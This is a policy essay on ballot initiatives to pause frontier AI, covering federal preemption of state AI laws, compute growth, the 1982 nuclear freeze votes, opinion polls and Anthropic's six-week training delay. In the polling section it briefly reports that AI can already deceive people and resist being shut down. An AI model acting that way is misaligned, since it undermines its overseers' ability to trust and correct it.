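Congress can settle most of these questions by passing a law. Gorsuch noted in *Ross* that pork producers had repeatedly asked Congress to displace state rules, without success. AI companies have been in a similar position. No federal statute preempts state laws on frontier AI, and attempts to override them have so far come mostly from the executive branch.

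President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order does not cancel any state law. The task force has an effect only if the Commerce Department refers a law to it, the Justice Department sues, and a judge blocks the law, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. States kept legislating in the meantime (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)).

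On April 24 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) reports that this appears to be the federal government's first court action against a state AI law since the order. Colorado's was the only state AI law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law forced developers to discriminate by race and sex, an argument that has no obvious use against a compute limit.

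Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a judge had considered blocking it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May, before any ruling, the state replaced it with a milder law based on giving people notice. The lawsuit may have contributed to that change. California's legislature could not replace an initiative law as easily.

The Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. EPIC is probably right that a policy statement can't preempt state law by itself, since it doesn't have the force of law.

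Proposals in Congress are a bigger threat. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's three-year limit on state rules. That limit could have displaced all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress passed it in 2027, it would still be in force during the 2028 vote.

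In July they introduced the narrower *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The second area expressly includes any catastrophic-risk requirement that developers obtain certification or approval before training a model, which is almost exactly what the 2028 initiative would impose.

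The bill is less clear about a stricter measure, a flat ban on training above 10²⁷ operations with no option to apply for a certificate, because such a ban doesn't fit neatly into any of the three areas. Developers would argue that it conflicts with the bill's emergency system, which lets the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. A judge could well conclude that Congress wanted short suspensions based on evidence about particular models, and that a standing state ban would interfere with that system.

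The bill would still let states keep general laws that don't target AI developers. CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general is already trying to use the courts to stop OpenAI from developing its products until a judge finds them safe. That is close to the pause in the initiative, but it involves a judge instead of a commission and no popular vote. The bill also exempts laws protecting minors, so Congress would have been much less likely to override the abandoned chatbot initiatives than a limit on training.

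On November 19 Trahan proposed amending the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would also let states pass stricter laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Neither approach would probably preempt the 2028 initiative, because it is stricter than the federal rules, but the July wording probably would.

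*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar in September. The bill would let the federal government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text.

Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). That makes a law protecting stricter state rules more likely than it was, but Trump could veto it. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) argued in June that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise, and that is still true. Developers who saw a strong initiative coming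 in California would have a good reason to accept a compromise, even if it meant federal safety rules they would otherwise oppose.

### What a Swiss vote could reach

Swiss voters would face few of these legal obstacles. No higher Swiss law could override a successful initiative, and Swiss judges would not strike it down for burdening trade between cantons. Google has thousands of employees in Zurich, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opened research offices there.

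An initiative with the same limit of 10²⁷ operations could stop companies from training models above that limit in Switzerland, but nobody there appears to be close to training one. Apertus, an open model that Swiss universities released in 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 1/160 of the limit. Alps, the supercomputer the universities used, has nearly 11,000 advanced chips and would need more than seven years to reach the limit if it did nothing else.

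A wider text could forbid anyone in Switzerland to work on training such a model, wherever the computers are. This part of a Swiss vote would affect companies, because they chose Zurich for its researchers. Many of these researchers have ties to the city's technical university, and some would quit rather than leave the city. However, most of the work could continue in London or California, and companies would have years to move it between the first signatures and the vote.

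Switzerland could also ban the sale of uncertified models. It has nine million people, less than a quarter of California's population, so a developer would lose little by withdrawing. Swiss companies and hospitals would then lose access to the newest models. The government would also worry about retaliation from the United States, which imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods in 2025 and lowered it months later after negotiations.

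A yes vote might also produce a weaker law than the initiative's sponsors intended. In 2014 the Swiss approved an initiative requiring annual limits on immigration. Parliament did not want to break an agreement with the European Union, so in 2016 it passed a law that gave local job seekers some priority but set no annual limits on EU citizens. Parliament could similarly weaken an AI initiative by interpreting "training" narrowly or by recognizing safety certificates issued by American officials.

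## Speed, international rivalry and public support for an AI pause

A legally binding popular vote on AI could still come too late. In September 1986, Swiss campaigners began collecting signatures for a ten-year halt to new nuclear plants, and the country voted in September 1990. Reactors barely changed in that time. AI, however, went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading AI developers in about four years, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

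### How much changes before a vote

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 6-fold in two years and 39-fold in four.

| Vote | Launch | Voting day | Months | Growth in compute sold per quarter over that time, at today's rate |
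|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss halt to new nuclear plants | September 1986 | September 1990 | 48 | 39-fold |
| Swiss moratorium on modified crops | February 2003 | November 2005 | 33 | 12-fold |
| California's Proposition 37, on food labels | November 2011 | November 2012 | 12 | 2.5-fold |

The Swiss periods run from the start of signature collection, and the Californian one from the filing of the measure. California is faster, but its voters normally decide initiatives only in November of even years. A campaign that started this month would wait 23 months for a vote, long enough for nearly sixfold growth.

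These figures depend on the trend continuing, and growth has already slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023. If sales doubled only every 18 months, they would grow about 6-fold in four years instead of 39-fold. Chip sales are only a rough guide to what the best models can do. Even so, campaigners must settle their text before they collect signatures, and by voting day many more companies may be able to train a model that only a few could train at the start.

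A law that took years to pass can still work quickly if it sets a trigger in advance or gives an agency standing powers. California's nuclear laws of 1976, for example, blocked new plants until officials made a finding about waste. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait.

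This is a good answer to the complaint that legislation can't keep up with each new model, but voters would still have to create the agency before anyone needed it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If those companies are right, a Swiss initiative launched today would probably come to a vote after AI research had been automated. The agency's officials would also have to use their powers, and many Americans doubt they would use them well. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI.

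### The nuclear freeze votes of 1982

Speed matters partly because other countries are building the same technology. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Americans voted on a comparable question in 1982, when about 30% of the country's voters were asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop building nuclear weapons, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*.

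The idea came from Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher who in 1980 called on both countries to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts supported a freeze that November, and more than 150 Vermont town meetings did so in March 1982. Wisconsin held the first statewide vote on September 14, on an advisory question its legislature had put on the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*. Nine more states and Washington, DC, voted on November 2.

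| Place | Voted for the freeze |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin | About 76% |
| Massachusetts | About 74% |
| Washington, DC | About 70% |
| New Jersey | 66.0% |
| Oregon | About 62% |
| Rhode Island | 58.7% |
| North Dakota | About 58% |
| Montana | About 57% |
| Michigan | About 57% |
| California | 52.3% |
| Arizona | Less than half; the only state defeat |

Dozens of cities and counties voted too. Jagoda (1982), in *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*, counted 29 that approved a freeze in November, including Chicago, Philadelphia and Anchorage, and described the day's votes as the largest referendum in American history. The average result that day was about 60% to 40% in favor.

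None of these nuclear freeze votes could stop the production or deployment of weapons, and most only told a state official to send a message. Californians ordered their governor to write to the president and other federal officials. In Massachusetts the question, preserved in the City of Somerville's election archive, was whether a state official should inform the president and Congress of the people's wishes. New Jersey's advisory question also called for spending the savings on tax cuts and human services, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*. Rhode Island's was a recommendation to the president, according to Ballotpedia's *Rhode Island Freeze on Production and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons, Proposal 10*. Arizona's measure would have required a letter from the governor and made the last Sunday in May "Peace Sunday", according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition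 201, Peace Sunday and Nuclear Weapons Freeze Initiative (1982)*.

The nuclear freeze campaigners addressed rivalry with the Soviet Union by wording their proposal as a freeze that both countries would join and that each could check, so no voter had to support the United States stopping alone. Support depended heavily on those conditions. A New York Times and CBS News poll in May 1982 found 72% in favor of a freeze, but most people opposed one if the Soviet Union could cheat without being caught or would end up stronger.

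Congress was divided. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. The November elections gave the Democrats 26 more seats, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. An amendment would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile. In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the freeze aside.

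The freeze never happened. American missiles began arriving in West Germany in late 1983, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986. Historians disagree about whether the campaign influenced later arms treaties. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Confronting the Bomb* (2009) that public pressure pushed President Reagan toward negotiation. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, later said the White House took the movement seriously because it threatened support in Congress for new weapons. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) gives more weight to the war scares of autumn 1983. Others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons.

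The dates support a limited version of Wittner's view. Reagan said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and talks on long-range weapons began that June. The movement was large by then, but most of the statewide votes were months away. The votes may have made it harder for Reagan to abandon talks, but they can't explain why he started them, or why the Soviet Union accepted in 1987 terms it had refused in 1983.

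A mutual freeze on AI would be harder to check than a freeze on missiles. Satellites could count missile silos. They can also photograph a large data center, but the images don't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Inspectors would need access to the chips or the companies' records.

The balance of power is also different. Reagan objected that a nuclear freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage, whereas an AI freeze today would preserve an American one. That should make it easier to win over American voters but harder to get China to agree. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which gives the two governments at least a starting point.

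Campaigners could copy the 1982 wording and ask a state's voters to support a verifiable pause by both countries. Such a vote would avoid most of the legal problems that a binding state pause would face. In California, though, the question might have to come from the legislature. The state's supreme court ruled in 1984 that initiatives must enact laws, not just express voters' wishes to Congress, but in 2016 it allowed legislators to put an advisory question on the ballot.

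### What the polls found

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research center. In that survey, 64% said AI was moving too fast, including 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats, while 8% answered "too slow".

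Thinking that a technology is moving too fast is a long way from voting to stop it, and support for a halt depends on what pollsters offer as the alternative. Four surveys asked about this more directly:

- Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) questioned 2,000 adults in a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that has campaigned for a pause.
- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) questioned 1,007 likely voters in June, recruited from online panels that people choose to join.
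- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults nationwide four options for what American AI companies should do.
- A second Bryson Gillette survey asked 1,000 registered voters in September 2026 about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", as Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

| Survey | Proposal | Result |
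|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Pause advanced AI immediately until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favor |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Temporarily ban AI more powerful than today's, or have no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, or one of three other options | 30% stop; 47% slow down |
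| Bryson Gillette, 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |

Support for the same ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was strict rules rather than no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also concluded in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The 2025 result is probably the least reliable, though it looks the most encouraging for campaigners. Respondents had just worked through long lists of AI's possible benefits and dangers, which few voters will do. They could also support several approaches at once. "Regulation like software" was at least as popular as an immediate pause, so at least a quarter of them must have supported both.

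These figures would probably fall during a campaign, as support for initiatives often does. Proposition 37 ended 12 points below its level in a September poll. The same drop would take support for a ban on more powerful AI from 63% to 51%, and support for a ban on superintelligence from 58% to 46%. This is only a rough guide, because one campaign is a poor basis for predicting another, and people who oppose something in a survey may not vote for a law against it.

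The fall could easily be larger. California already has a law on frontier AI, so voters who reject an initiative there would still be keeping some regulation. Opponents could point to that law or support a slightly stronger one, and either would be close to the alternative that won 66% to 21%.

A measure that required companies to pass a safety test would have a better chance with voters than one that told them to stop. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. If no company could pass the test, the measure would have the same effect as a pause. Opponents would certainly point this out, and support would fall once voters heard how strict the test was, but it would start much higher than support for a pause.

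Appeals to competition with China also seem fairly weak so far. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. But the freeze polls of 1982 show that people can quickly change their answer when told that a rival would gain.

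### Whether voters care enough

Quinnipiac found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. An initiative mainly about losing control of AI would address the less common worry.

These surveys measured concern about AI by itself, not compared with concern about housing costs or health care. The November exit poll doesn't settle how they compare, because it grouped AI with data centers.

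An initiative can pass without being about voters' most important concern, because everyone who turns out to vote for a governor or president will find it on the same ballot. The Swiss rated the 2005 crop moratorium as less important than the 1998 gene initiative, but only the moratorium passed. Low interest hurts a campaign more at the start, when it needs donors and signatures. It also makes it easier for advertising to change people's opinions.

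### Arguments over a pause by law

The most ambitious proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

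The argument for using the law is that no company can safely slow down while its competitors continue. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made this point about countries as well as companies, although they asked for the tools to slow AI down, not for a ban. This is a strong argument for rules that bind every developer, but a weaker one for a state initiative, which would bind only those within the state's legal reach.

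Reason's objection, that the bill would criminalize AI people already use, is hard to avoid. A law that applied only once superintelligence appeared could be too late, so the bill had to list warning signs. But the earlier the warning signs, the more likely that existing systems already show them. Congress can correct a bad definition with an ordinary vote, whereas one in a California initiative could stay in force until the next statewide election.

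Advocates of a popular vote can reply that elected officials and companies have not earned the public's trust. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in the AP-NORC survey 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry shouldn't regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. This supports public control, but a legislature or regulator could provide that equally well. Initiatives also don't reliably keep companies out, since OpenAI wrote one in 2025.

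Some critics on the left want public control but no moratorium. In April 2026 the socialist magazine Jacobin called a halt to data centers "a massive strategic blunder for the Left". Its article *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, a response to a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, warned that a halt meant to limit the concentration of wealth would probably increase it.

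If nobody could build new data centers, the companies that already owned them would face less competition and could charge more. A limit on the size of training runs wouldn't have quite the same effect, because it would restrict the biggest companies first.

Jacobin argues more broadly that halting a technology is no substitute for deciding how to govern it. The Swiss crop moratorium supports this, since parliament has used it for two decades to put off permanent rules. But a government can do both. The threat of a vote led California's legislators to write lasting nuclear laws in 1976 and Swiss officials to tighten nuclear licensing in 1979. Without a deadline or a halt, AI companies also have little reason to hurry a debate about rules that would restrict them.

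Other people doubt that voters should decide technical questions at all, and much of the public seems to agree. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, respondents' top choices to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI were international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific organizations, followed by AI companies in fourth place.

It is reasonable to doubt that voters know enough to set a precise compute limit or judge whether a particular model is safe. The doubt is less convincing when the question is how much risk to accept in return for faster progress, because expertise doesn't settle that. Experts also disagree. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this would take many years of slower development. Voters could decide how much risk to accept and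 leave the testing to specialists, much as they could with a new medicine.

Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the public's caution either. Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of current AI, and those who scored high supported stricter regulation than those who scored low. The test partly built in this result, because it gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down. People who described themselves as experts, and those who worked in technology, were more open to unrestricted development. This may be because they understand AI better or because they are thinking of their jobs.

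### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company can also pause voluntarily. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a model. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

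In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used his group's forecasting model to estimate how much each measure would slow AI development.

| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| One company delays one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait before using each new model in AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research |
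| A 60–90 day wait of the same kind | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research |

The six-week delay therefore slowed progress by only about 5% to 7% of its length, mainly because researchers could keep looking for better methods and use them when training resumed. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and all these figures are very uncertain. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that companies apply these periods the whole time AI is speeding up its own development.

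Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he explained that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because a six-week pause may erase much of Anthropic's lead without changing when somebody builds a dangerous model.

Campaigners should therefore consider carefully what a halt would cover. A law that stopped only large training runs would let companies keep improving their methods with smaller experiments and catch up quickly if the halt ended. A limit on using new models for AI research might slow development more, but it would be much harder to enforce. Officials can measure a training run, but they would struggle to see what employees ask a model to do.

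A Californian halt could bind several leading companies at once, which is a big advantage over a voluntary pause, but it would not cover developers elsewhere. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company stopped and Chinese developers continued at the same pace, the next dangerous capability would arrive 6 to 12 months late. The delay might be longer because Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models.

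Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He would resume research only if China refused, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

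Lifland's plan is less vulnerable to the rivalry objection than a permanent halt by one country would be, but it depends on reaching an agreement before the lead runs out. The American and Soviet governments took six years to sign a treaty on medium-range missiles after they began negotiating in 1981.
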